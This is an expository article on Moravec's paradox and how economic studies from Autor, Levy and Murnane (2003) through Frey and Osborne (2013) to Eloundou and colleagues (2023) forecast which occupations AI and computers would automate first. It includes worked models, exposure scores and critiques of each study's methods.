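# Moravec's paradox in forecasts of which jobs AI automates first

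## Moravec's paradox and the routine-task model of 2003

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it is easier to give a machine adult-level reasoning than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He noted that computers at the time could play checkers and take intelligence tests at an adult's level but could barely, if at all, see and move as well as an infant. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and other AI researchers made much the same point in the 1980s.

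The paradox matters for employment because some occupations rely more on reasoning and others more on perception and physical handling. If machines master reasoning first, automation should affect office and professional workers before cleaners and gardeners. Three influential studies have dealt with this ordering. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane explained which kinds of work computers had taken over since the 1960s. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne extended their model in 2013 and ranked occupations by risk of automation. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how much of each occupation language models could affect.

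Research of this kind separates tasks from occupations. A task is one activity, such as drafting a letter, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks done by one kind of worker. A machine can therefore take over a task without eliminating the occupation. In later studies, "exposure" means the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. High exposure may or may not lead to job losses, since a worker whose tasks go faster may become redundant or may get more done.

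### Moravec's explanation and Pinker's forecast

Moravec explained the paradox by the age of the skills. Animals have always needed skills such as sight, balance and grasp to find food and escape predators. Moravec estimated that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had time to make the older skills both very good and largely unconscious, so people use them without effort and cannot tell an engineer how to copy them. Long division feels hard because human brains are poorly suited to it, although the steps are few and simple. If this is right, skills that evolved earlier should be harder to copy, and the effort a person feels is a poor guide to that difficulty.

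Moravec did not think the barrier was permanent. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like sensing and movement possible. On that account, the obstacle was largely a shortage of computing power.

In *The Language Instinct*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1994) used the observation to forecast which jobs machines would threaten. Pinker wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Programs already outperformed most experts at recommending treatments for bacterial infections and at investing pension funds, but recognising a face, lifting a pencil or walking across a room remained among the hardest problems in engineering. Pinker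 therefore expected the next generation of machines to threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be "secure in their jobs for decades to come".

Gardeners and cooks on that list were considered safe because their work depends on manual skill and vision, but a receptionist mostly talks to people. Pinker counted understanding a sentence among the tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. The forecast thus rested on two separate assumptions, that machines would struggle with physical work and that they would struggle with language. In a 2018 passage that appears in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Gries and Naudé still gave a very similar list of workers who would be hardest for new technology to replace: security staff, cleaners, gardeners, receptionists and chefs.

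### Routine and non-routine tasks

Autor and two colleagues started from a puzzle in labour economics. Industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. Economists called this pattern skill-biased technical change, but the term did not explain why it occurred. The three proposed to find the cause by asking what computers do.

Autor and colleagues began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A modern computer is much faster, but it also follows stored instructions that fix in advance what it will do in every contingency. The researchers therefore called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A routine task in this sense need not be dull or simple; calculation is routine, though many people find it difficult. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough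 to write them as a program.

For this second category, Autor and colleagues drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's example was driving, a skill that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. Autor and colleagues also used driving, and classed both steering through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque as non-routine. Most adults find these tasks easy, but they require visual and motor processing that no one could then describe as programmable rules. The paper cites a 1997 book by Pinker for that claim. It does not mention or cite Moravec, so the paradox entered the best-known economic model of automation indirectly.

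Whether a machine can do a task depends on the task's surroundings as well as the movements it involves. Autor and colleagues counted moving a windshield into place on an assembly line as routine, because workers there methodically repeat one procedure. They credited the economist Herbert Simon with the idea that controlling the environment can make up for a machine's lack of flexibility.

Crossing the routine/non-routine distinction with the one between cognitive and manual work gives four cells, each with its own prediction.

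| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace much of the labour. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make the workers more productive. |
| **Manual** | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Computers do little to replace the workers and little to help them. |

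Autor and colleagues expected computers to leave non-routine manual workers, such as janitors and truck drivers, largely unaffected, neither replacing nor helping them. The prediction is easy to misremember as "safe", which leaves out the lack of help. For example, a searchable database can improve a lawyer's legal research but doesn't help a janitor clean more floors.

The table matches Pinker's forecast for the gardener but not for the stock analyst. Moravec and Pinker had treated reasoning as one broad ability that is easy for machines. Autor and colleagues divided it into tasks that follow rules, such as calculation and record-keeping, and tasks that do not, such as forming a hypothesis or persuading a client. They therefore expected analysts and engineers to be among the chief beneficiaries of cheap computing. They would also have worried more than Pinker about the receptionist, at least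 for the repetitive part of the work, since they had noted that computers had already taken over functions of telephone operators and cashiers.

### The model in numbers

The formal model is a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs used to make it:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is non-routine labour. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and measures the weight of non-routine work in production. Routine labour and computer capital are added together, which makes them perfect substitutes, so a unit of computing does the same work as a unit of routine labour. Non-routine labour multiplies this sum, so each unit of it becomes more productive as the sum grows. The only outside change is a fall in the price of computing. The routine wage must fall with that price, because no firm will pay a clerk more than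 it pays for a machine that does the same work.

Suppose β is 0.5, non-routine labour is fixed at 100, computing costs 0.5 per unit, and R is total routine input from people and computers together. Firms buy routine input until the last unit adds only as much output as it costs, which here means 0.5 × (100/R)^0.5 = 0.5, so R is 100. If the price of computing halves to 0.25, the same condition gives R = 400. The routine wage also halves, while the non-routine wage, 0.5 × (R/100)^0.5, doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. Output doubles from 100 to 200.

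Workers then respond to the new wages. Autor and colleagues assumed that each person can do both kinds of work, though not equally well, and chooses whichever pays them more. Before the price cut the two wages were equal, so only people at least as productive in non-routine work as in routine work chose it. Afterwards non-routine work pays four times as much per unit as routine work, so even someone a quarter as productive at it will switch. Routine labour therefore shrinks while routine input grows, and computers supply the whole increase. Holding non-routine labour at 100 was a simplification, but it doesn't affect the wage results, because firms expand routine input in proportion as people switch, which keeps both wages at the levels set by the price of computing.

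Autor and colleagues deliberately omitted non-routine manual work from their equation because they had concluded that computers neither strongly replace nor strongly assist it. Their formal model therefore makes no prediction about the type of work that matters most for Moravec's paradox.

### What the records showed

To test the model, the authors needed data on what people did at work, as well as their schooling and pay. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics. (Its successor is O*NET, the department's database of the tasks, skills and abilities involved in each occupation.) The authors averaged the ratings within each of roughly 450 broader occupations and matched them to workers in census and household-survey records from 1960 to 1998.

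The authors used one rating to measure each of five kinds of task. Mathematical reasoning measured non-routine analytic work, and responsibility for direction, control and planning measured non-routine interactive work. Work to set limits, tolerances or standards measured routine cognitive work. Finger dexterity measured routine manual work, and coordination of eye, hand and foot measured non-routine manual work. These measures are rough. The Labor Department's handbook gives baking from a recipe as an example of finger dexterity, and it rates pruning ornamental trees above driving a bus for coordination. By these measures, Pinker's gardener does non-routine work, and some of what Pinker's cook does is routine.

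"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" expresses each rating as a percentile of the 1960 distribution, so the average for every kind of task starts at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, as employment moved between occupations, the average rose by 11.5 points for non-routine interactive tasks and 6.8 for non-routine analytic tasks. It fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 for routine manual tasks. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, so their decline began at about the time computers arrived.

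The comparison between industries is better evidence than timing alone, which proves little. Industries with a routine share of work 10 percentage points higher in 1960 had, on average, computer use about 13 percentage points higher in 1997, though routine work explained only a tenth of the variation among the 140 industries. In each decade from the 1970s onward, the industries that computerised fastest also moved furthest from routine towards non-routine cognitive tasks. There was no significant relationship in the 1960s, as we would expect if computers caused the shift.

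The same shift happened within occupations. In 1976 the government's career handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers; by 2000 it described them as training staff and doing research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, those that adopted computers fastest between 1984 and 1997 showed larger declines in routine cognitive work when examiners revised their ratings. There was no such link within occupations for routine manual work, which leaves a gap in the evidence on manual tasks.

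Autor and colleagues also estimated how much of the growth in demand for college-educated workers changes in tasks could explain. The abstract gives 60 percent for 1970 to 1998. But in the underlying calculations, task changes attributable to computers explain 20 to 25 percent of the growth over that period, counting only movement between occupations. The share reaches 60 to 90 percent only for 1980 to 1998 and with changes within occupations included, so the abstract's figure is best read as the lower estimate for those later years. Autor and colleagues called the exercise illustrative because it treats computer adoption as an outside cause, although firms reorganise work as they buy computers.

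### Polanyi's paradox and job polarisation

Autor (2014), who co-developed the 2003 model, named its central constraint "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. People can do many things whose rules they cannot state, such as breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph. This makes such tasks hard to program.

Autor mentions Moravec this time, in the tenth footnote, where he remarks that computer scientists often call the same phenomenon Moravec's paradox. He preferred Polanyi's name because Polanyi's observation also explains the pattern. People invented logic and arithmetic to deal with formal problems, so the rules are already written down and a programmer can copy them. Movement, common sense, judgement and spoken language are capacities that humans evolved, and to program them someone must first work out what people are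 doing. Autor's reason is somewhat unfair to Moravec, whose own evolutionary explanation is nearly the same. The two paradoxes differ more in scope. Polanyi's implies that computers will struggle to replace both the professional who writes persuasive paragraphs and the cook who breaks eggs, while Moravec's implies this mainly for the cook.

That wider scope fit the employment figures. If computers take over work that follows rules, and such work is concentrated in the middle of the pay scale, then jobs should grow at the top and bottom, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Autor counted sales, office and administrative work, production work and machine operation as middle-skill occupations. Together they made up 60 percent of US employment in 1979, 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-wage occupations also lost employment share in all 16 European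 countries for which Autor reported figures. He listed trade, offshoring, weaker unions and a less effective minimum wage among the other causes, and thought it difficult to isolate the effect of any one.

On the evidence up to 2012, the routine-task model had predicted employment better than Pinker had. Professional and managerial jobs, which Pinker had thought were at risk, had grown strongly over the three decades, and clerical jobs had shrunk as a share of total employment. Both had been right about cleaners and cooks. Employment in service occupations grew by more than a tenth in the 1990s and again between 1999 and 2007. Pay in those jobs generally fell after 1999, and Autor suspected that people pushed out of middle-skill work were competing for them. Low pay in a growing occupation is compatible with the 2003 prediction that computers would do little for janitors.

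Other facts fitted the 2003 model less well. The 2003 paper had found non-routine manual work declining in every decade from 1960, whereas Autor's later figures show service jobs expanding from 1980. The measures probably explain part of the discrepancy, since a rating for eye, hand and foot coordination captures cattle farming and bus driving better than home care. Growth in highly skilled occupations also slowed sharply after 2000. Autor doubted that computers had begun to replace professionals, because investment in information technology had dropped at the same time, from almost 5 percent of GDP in 2000 to 3.5 percent in early 2014. He thought the slowdown was more likely due to the collapse in spending after the technology bubble.

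Warehouse work showed a different weakness in the 2003 model. Its table lists picking and sorting as routine manual tasks that machines could readily take over. In 2014 Autor reported that online retailers still employed large numbers of human pickers, because no robot could match their object recognition and dexterity at a workable cost. Amazon's Kiva robots carried shelves across a level floor to workers who handled the goods. A repetitive, easily described task can still depend on the kind of perception Moravec had in mind, and the 2003 model gave this too little weight.

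The most consequential assumption Autor, Levy and Murnane made was that a computer needs explicit instructions. They said this constraint held "at present", and mentioned in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. By 2014 Autor was describing machine learning, in which a program infers its own rules from examples, as an attempt at an "end-run" around Polanyi's paradox. He was not much impressed by the results. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but, in the same match, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. John Danaher, in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought that Autor was drawing conclusions about the future from the faults of early systems. Danaher added that a machine does not have to work as a person does in order to replace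 one, and that engineers could simplify a workplace and train machines on data from it at the same time.

Danaher's side of that argument has held up better. Systems trained on examples now draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses, which the paper classed as non-routine cognitive tasks, and no one had to write down the rules for either. Driverless cars now do some driving, the paper's standard example of a non-routine manual task. The production function can accommodate these changes, but its most encouraging result, that cheaper computing raises the non-routine wage, no longer holds. The worked example produced that result only because computers could not do non-routine work. Once a machine can substitute for non-routine labour too, its price sets a ceiling on the professional's wage, just as the price of computing did on the clerk's.

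## The forecasts of Brynjolfsson and McAfee and of Frey and Osborne

Driving was the standard example of a manual task beyond computers until October 2010, when Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Six years earlier, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, two of the three economists behind the 2003 model, had written that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cited Google's car in *Race Against the Machine* (2011), where they argued that computers were now making workers redundant well outside routine factory work. Brynjolfsson told the Boston radio station WBUR (2012) that the changes were surprising even technologists.

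### The jobs Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought were safe

Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014), in *The Second Machine Age*, discussed Moravec's paradox by name, called it broadly accurate and quoted Pinker's forecast about gardeners, receptionists and cooks. Their own examples included a robot with four stereo cameras that a Berkeley team had taught to fold towels. It took more than 24 minutes per towel, mostly spent looking for the towel and working out how to grasp it. They also described a jelly production line where machines filled, capped and labelled the jars, but a person still had to put the empty jars on the conveyor belt. The jars arrived loose in cardboard boxes, never in quite the same position, and ordinary factory automation could not handle that variation.

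Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that cooks, gardeners, repairmen, carpenters, dentists and home health aides were in no short-term danger. Unlike Pinker, they did not include receptionists. They also rejected his forecast that analysts and engineers were at risk. They thought people would keep an advantage in coming up with good new ideas, in complex communication and in recognising patterns outside a narrow frame. They had never seen a truly creative machine, and described attempts to build software that writes good software as "abject failures". Moravec's paradox therefore accounted for only the part of their forecast about manual work.

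Like Autor, they did not think a job would pay well just because it was safe from automation, since displaced office workers such as medical billing specialists might compete for jobs as home health aides.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not expect the human advantage in manual work to last either. They were impressed by Baxter, a $20,000 factory robot that a worker could train by guiding its arms through a task, and wrote that the machines in the demonstration room were "blowing past Moravec's paradox". In *The jobs that AI can't replace* (2015), an article for the BBC, they listed three human advantages: creative work, social interaction and physical dexterity. They thought dexterity was the most likely to change. In *When the automatons explode*, an excerpt from a later book, they described a San Francisco restaurant where customers ordered, paid and collected their meals without meeting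 an employee, but where people still did the cooking.

### How Frey and Osborne ranked 702 occupations

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne had already quantified much the same three advantages in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They called them engineering bottlenecks, because machines' lack of these abilities delays the automation of jobs that need them. Their model kept the production function of the 2003 model but replaced routine labour with "susceptible" labour. They argued that, with enough data, computers could take over almost any task outside the bottlenecks, even if no one could write down its rules.

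The first bottleneck was perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble identifying objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular ones and recovering after dropping something. The second was creative intelligence. A program can easily produce something new, but its designers must specify which new things are valuable, and people disagree about that and change their minds. The third was social intelligence. Chatbots had so far failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, that they were human. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the large amount of common-sense knowledge that people have but find difficult to articulate.

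To measure the bottlenecks, Frey and Osborne chose nine variables from the O*NET database:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job requires work in cramped spaces.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

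Frey and Osborne then met with a group of machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing those they were most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that existing equipment, given enough data, could do all its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They took into account that an employer might simplify the tasks first.

That left 632 occupations without a label. For these Frey and Osborne used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. The classifier knows each occupation only as a set of nine ratings, and it gives similar answers for similar ratings. If the labelled occupations that most resemble roofing mostly have a 1, roofing gets a high probability. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near one half, which is best read as "don't know". In mathematical terms, the classifier estimates a score *f*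 for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 about 0.95, and a score of −3 about 0.05. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which lets the score vary with the ratings in any smooth pattern. Originality, for example, can affect the score a lot in one kind of job and hardly at all in another.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and comparing its predictions with the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It had an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0, so guessing would score 0.5.

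This is a good score, but it only measures agreement with the labels, not whether the labels were right. Frey and Osborne were right that the test showed their judgements to be "systematically and consistently related" to the O*NET ratings. But the same people made the same sort of judgement about both halves. If they had wrongly marked every driving job as automatable, the classifier would have learned the error from one half and reproduced it on the other, and the AUC would have been just as high.

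The classifier's results sometimes differed from the researchers' labels. The researchers had labelled waiters, maids, and hunters and trappers as not automatable, but their final probabilities of automation were 0.94, 0.69 and 0.77. Surveyors and judicial law clerks had been labelled automatable, but their probabilities were 0.38 and 0.41. Frey and Osborne treated such differences as corrections of probable labelling mistakes. For maids, at least, the original label seems more consistent with their description of homes as cluttered and full of irregular objects.

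### What the 47 percent means

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. These occupations made up 47 percent of US employment in 2010, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 percent of employment was at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent refers to jobs that could technically be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they did not model wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance or the creation of new jobs. The total also depends on the cutoff for high risk, since maids and delivery drivers, both at 0.69, fall just below it.

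### An order that runs against the paradox

Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. In the first wave, computers would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office and administrative support staff, and workers in production. They would also replace many workers in service, sales and construction. Automation would then slow, with installation, maintenance and repair work automated gradually as robots became more dexterous. Creative and social jobs would be automated last.

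The office clerks are where Moravec's paradox would put them, but most of the rest is the wrong way round. These are some of the probabilities from the appendix:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 |
| Electricians | 0.15 |
| Plumbers | 0.35 |
| Carpenters | 0.72 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |
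| Roofers | 0.90 |
| Landscaping and groundskeeping workers | 0.95 |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 |
| Receptionists | 0.96 |

These estimates reverse Pinker's forecast. The three occupations he had called secure are at the bottom of this table, with probabilities of 0.95 or 0.96. Chemical engineers, whose work is similar to that of the petrochemical engineers he thought were in danger, got 0.017, and financial analysts got 0.23. Frey and Osborne also expected job polarisation to end, with computers mainly replacing people in low-paid, low-skilled work from then on.

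Frey and Osborne arrived at this order even though they considered the main problems of perception and manipulation in robotics unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two. They thought engineers could often get around these problems. Amazon's warehouse robots found their way by reading bar-code stickers on the floor, driverless cars relied on detailed road maps, and builders could assemble parts of a house in a factory, where conditions hardly vary. Moravec is not in the paper's reference list, and Marvin Minsky, who had made the same observation, appears only in a footnote, as an example of someone who predicted human-level AI far too early.

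The nine variables also contributed to the result. Average manual dexterity is 36 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones, the reverse of what we would expect if dexterity protected jobs. Originality shows the expected pattern, with averages of 32 and 51, and so do the social variables. In practice, the ranking mostly separates jobs that need creative and social skills from jobs that don't.

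One likely reason is that O*NET rates dexterity by how much skill a task demands of a person. It lists screwing in a light bulb as an example of low manual dexterity and open-heart surgery as an example of high manual dexterity. But to change a bulb in someone's home, a robot has to find the lamp, reach it without knocking anything over and grip the glass without breaking it. If Moravec was right that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, a scale based on human skill will tend to underrate the obstacles to automating ordinary manual work.

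Frey and Osborne wrote that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", because programs could learn from large databases of code. Yet the same method gave applications developers a probability of only 0.042. The classifier used only the nine ratings and the 70 labels, and none of the labelled occupations was a programming job, so what Frey and Osborne knew about automatic programming could not directly affect the probabilities.

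### Whole occupations or single tasks

The main criticism of the study is that employers rarely automate whole occupations. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made this case in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They used a survey in which workers reported their tasks, and found that people with the same job title often do quite different things. Many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. Using the same 70 percent threshold, Arntz and colleagues put only 9 percent of jobs at high risk, on average across 21 countries.

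This is a strong objection to the 47 percent estimate but a weaker one to the ranking of jobs by risk, since Arntz and colleagues also found the highest risk among workers with little education and low pay.

Frey and Osborne gave a partial answer in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They pointed out that nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Electric street lights made the lamplighter's job easier, and then central switching made it unnecessary. An economist who went through the lamplighter's tasks one by one would have concluded that the job was safe. The example is good, but it doesn't justify the high scores for roofers and gardeners, because a lighting company can redesign its own lamps, whereas a roofer works on a different house every few weeks and has to take each one as it is.

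### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

The section of the 2023 article headed "Moravec's paradox" opens with Moravec's sentence about checkers and one-year-olds, and Frey and Osborne say that the challenge is still relevant. Cars and robots had succeeded mainly in structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. Frey and Osborne add that society demands far more reliability from a machine that moves, because nobody can undo a fatal traffic accident the way a person can delete a false sentence from an essay. This reason for the delay is unrelated to evolution or computing power.

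Frey and Osborne recalled that in 2013 they had regarded unstructured manual work as a safe haven from automation. That fairly describes what they had written about bottlenecks, but not their table, which gives roofers and groundskeepers, who do some of the least structured work there is, automation probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95.

Frey and Osborne conceded that social intelligence protected jobs much less than they had forecast. Chatbots could now hold a conversation, and Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers, although negotiation was one of the nine variables they had used to identify jobs safe from automation. Their new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it too. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. Telemarketers had been at the top of the 2013 ranking, with a 0.99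 probability of automation, but travel agents had been at 0.099. They expected work that depends on meeting people and earning their trust over time to remain human, partly because language models "don't have bodies". The remaining social barrier to automation is thus mostly physical, which is closer to Moravec's view than to the original forecast.

Frey and Osborne defended the creative bottleneck more firmly. They argued that generative AI recombines existing work, and Frey told Fortune (2023) that it was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". AI does best when it has a clear target, such as the score in a video game, and people who want something entirely new can't give it one. They also doubted that larger models would help much, because training sets might not get much bigger, training was already very expensive, and it was unclear how fast investment would continue. Without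 major breakthroughs, they expected the bottlenecks they had identified in 2013 to hold for the foreseeable future.

### The creative bottleneck in 2026

The forecast has not held in mathematics. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and it is hard to call such results variations on earlier work. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of computerisation because the job involves developing new principles, and AI systems can now do some of that.

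Similarly, AI systems now routinely write working programs, whereas twelve years earlier Brynjolfsson and McAfee had seen only failures in automated programming.

Still, these successes fit one part of Frey and Osborne's argument fairly well. They had said that the obstacle to machine creativity was specifying what counts as good. That obstacle hardly exists for proofs, because a computer can check each step. Much of programming is similar, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Frey and Osborne wrongly assumed that a job requiring originality must also lack a clear target. Their argument is stronger for work whose quality is a matter of taste, where no such check exists, so the low score they gave novelists is better justified than the one they gave mathematicians.

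Knowing what a machine can do is not enough to predict what will happen to the people who used to do that work. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians usually teach and decide which problems are worth solving, and programmers have to find out what users need. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne compared generative AI to satellite navigation, which allowed people who did not know a city to drive a taxi there. When Uber arrived in a city, the hourly earnings of existing drivers fell by about 10 percent, but the number of jobs did not fall. Frey and Osborne expected something similar for writers and programmers, since early experiments had shown that the least experienced gained most from AI assistance. If they are right, experienced writers and programmers could lose income well before their occupations begin to shrink.

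## Language-model exposure studies and the reversed ranking

Frey and Osborne ranked most manual and clerical work at higher risk of automation than professional work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb 2019) produced a contrary ranking for AI three years before the release of ChatGPT. Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with that of job descriptions, on the theory that patents show what a technology will soon be able to do. For AI, Webb collected 16,400 patents that mentioned terms such as "neural network" and extracted verb-noun pairs such as "diagnose disease" from their titles. An occupation scored high if its O*NET task descriptions, especially for important and frequent tasks, contained many of the same pairs. Webb did the same for robotics and software, and found that low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software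 and high-wage jobs to AI.

In the Brookings Institution report *What jobs are affected by AI?*, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) applied Webb's AI scores to the US workforce. The scores are in standard deviations from the average. Market research analysts scored 3.03, sales managers 2.77 and computer programmers 1.96, while restaurant cooks scored −1.37. Exposure rose with pay up to about the 90th percentile and then fell.

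In its online summary of *What jobs are affected by AI?*, Brookings described workers with bachelor's degrees as more than five times as exposed as workers with only a high school diploma. That ratio is misleading because a score of zero means average exposure rather than none. The two groups scored 0.21 and 0.04, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

The report is good evidence that analysts and programmers were more exposed than earlier forecasts had suggested, but its averages for broad occupational groups don't show a general reversal between office and manual work. Farming, fishing and forestry had the highest average score, at 1.48. Production (0.84), repair (0.46) and construction (0.39) all scored above management (0.25) and legal work (0.14), and office support scored −0.34. Manual jobs could score high because the patents Webb analyzed covered systems that spot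 defects or control engines and robots, as well as ones that predict and classify.

### How Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks

Once ChatGPT existed, researchers could ask what a working system would do for a given task instead of inferring it from patents. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) did this in *GPTs are GPTs* for 19,265 tasks in O*NET's 1,016 occupations. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies like the steam engine.

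Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs to do it by at least half with no loss of quality. They considered quality unchanged if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. They called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary, and set it high partly because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

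Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and a model that could take in 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless someone supplied it. They then chose one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No exposure: the model does not halve the time, or the quality drops | Cleaning and repairing equipment |
| E1 | Direct exposure: a chat window alone halves the time | Translating a text, summarising a medium-length document |
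| E2 | Exposure with added software built on the model | Searching a company's records, suggesting replies to a customer service agent |
| E3 | Exposure if the system can also handle images | Reading scanned documents, editing pictures |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for the analysis. They labelled many tasks themselves and gave others to contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They also had GPT-4 label every task, using a rubric adjusted to bring the model's labels closer to human ones.

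The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed (labelled E1) for 81 percent of tasks. Each gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, so random labelling at those rates would have produced about 75 percent agreement. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22. Agreement was much further above chance on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software, at 82 percent compared with about 50 percent by chance.

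For each occupation, Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four are exposed only with added software and four are not exposed. Then α is 0.2, β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and ζ is 0.6. The half weight in β reflects the extra investment the software requires. A β of 0.4 does not mean the work would take 40 percent less time. An occupation would also have a β of 0.4 if none of its ten tasks were directly exposed and eight were exposed only with added software.

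### Which occupations came first and last

About 15 percent of all tasks were directly exposed, and between 47 and 56 percent were exposed when added software was counted. Eloundou and colleagues used the β score to estimate that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the choice of score. With the human labels, it is 3 percent under α and 49 percent under ζ.

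Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed, though many low-paid ones also scored high. Exposure also rose with the preparation a job requires, up to the level of a bachelor's degree:

| Preparation needed | Example occupations | Mean β, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, floor sanders | 0.06 |
| 3 to 12 months | Bank tellers, customer service representatives | 0.16 |
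| 1 to 2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | 0.26 |
| 2 to 4 years | Database administrators, graphic designers | 0.47 |
| More than 4 years | Lawyers, pharmacists | 0.43 |

Exposure varies with the type of training as well as its length. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship had an average β of 0.04, compared with 0.42 for those that require no on-the-job training.

Survey researchers had the highest β under the human labels (84 percent), followed by writers and authors (83 percent), interpreters and translators (82 percent) and public relations specialists (81 percent). Mathematicians and tax preparers had a ζ of 100 percent. Frey and Osborne had ranked writers and mathematicians among the occupations least likely to be automated. Interpreters also had the highest α, at 77 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Pinker's assumption that machines would struggle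 to understand a sentence.

At the other end were 34 occupations in which neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. They include stonemasons, dishwashers, short-order cooks, motorcycle mechanics, meat packers, pile-driver operators and roofers' helpers. Some manual occupations scored higher than one would expect. Barbers, for example, scored higher because the calculation ignored how important each task is to the job.

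When Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure scores with O*NET's skill ratings, exposure rose with the importance of programming and writing but fell with the importance of science and critical thinking. So in 2023, the raters expected models to help more with producing text and code than with the abstract thought that Moravec had considered easy for machines. AI has since become much better at reasoning, so some of those labels are probably out of date, but researchers at Anthropic still used β in 2026 to estimate what language models could theoretically do.

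### Comparison with earlier measures

Eloundou and colleagues used a regression to see how well older measures predicted their measure of language-model exposure. Together with wages, the older measures explained between 60 and 73 percent of the variation. Webb's software score and a measure of routine cognitive work were associated with higher exposure, and Webb's robot score and a measure of routine manual work with lower exposure.

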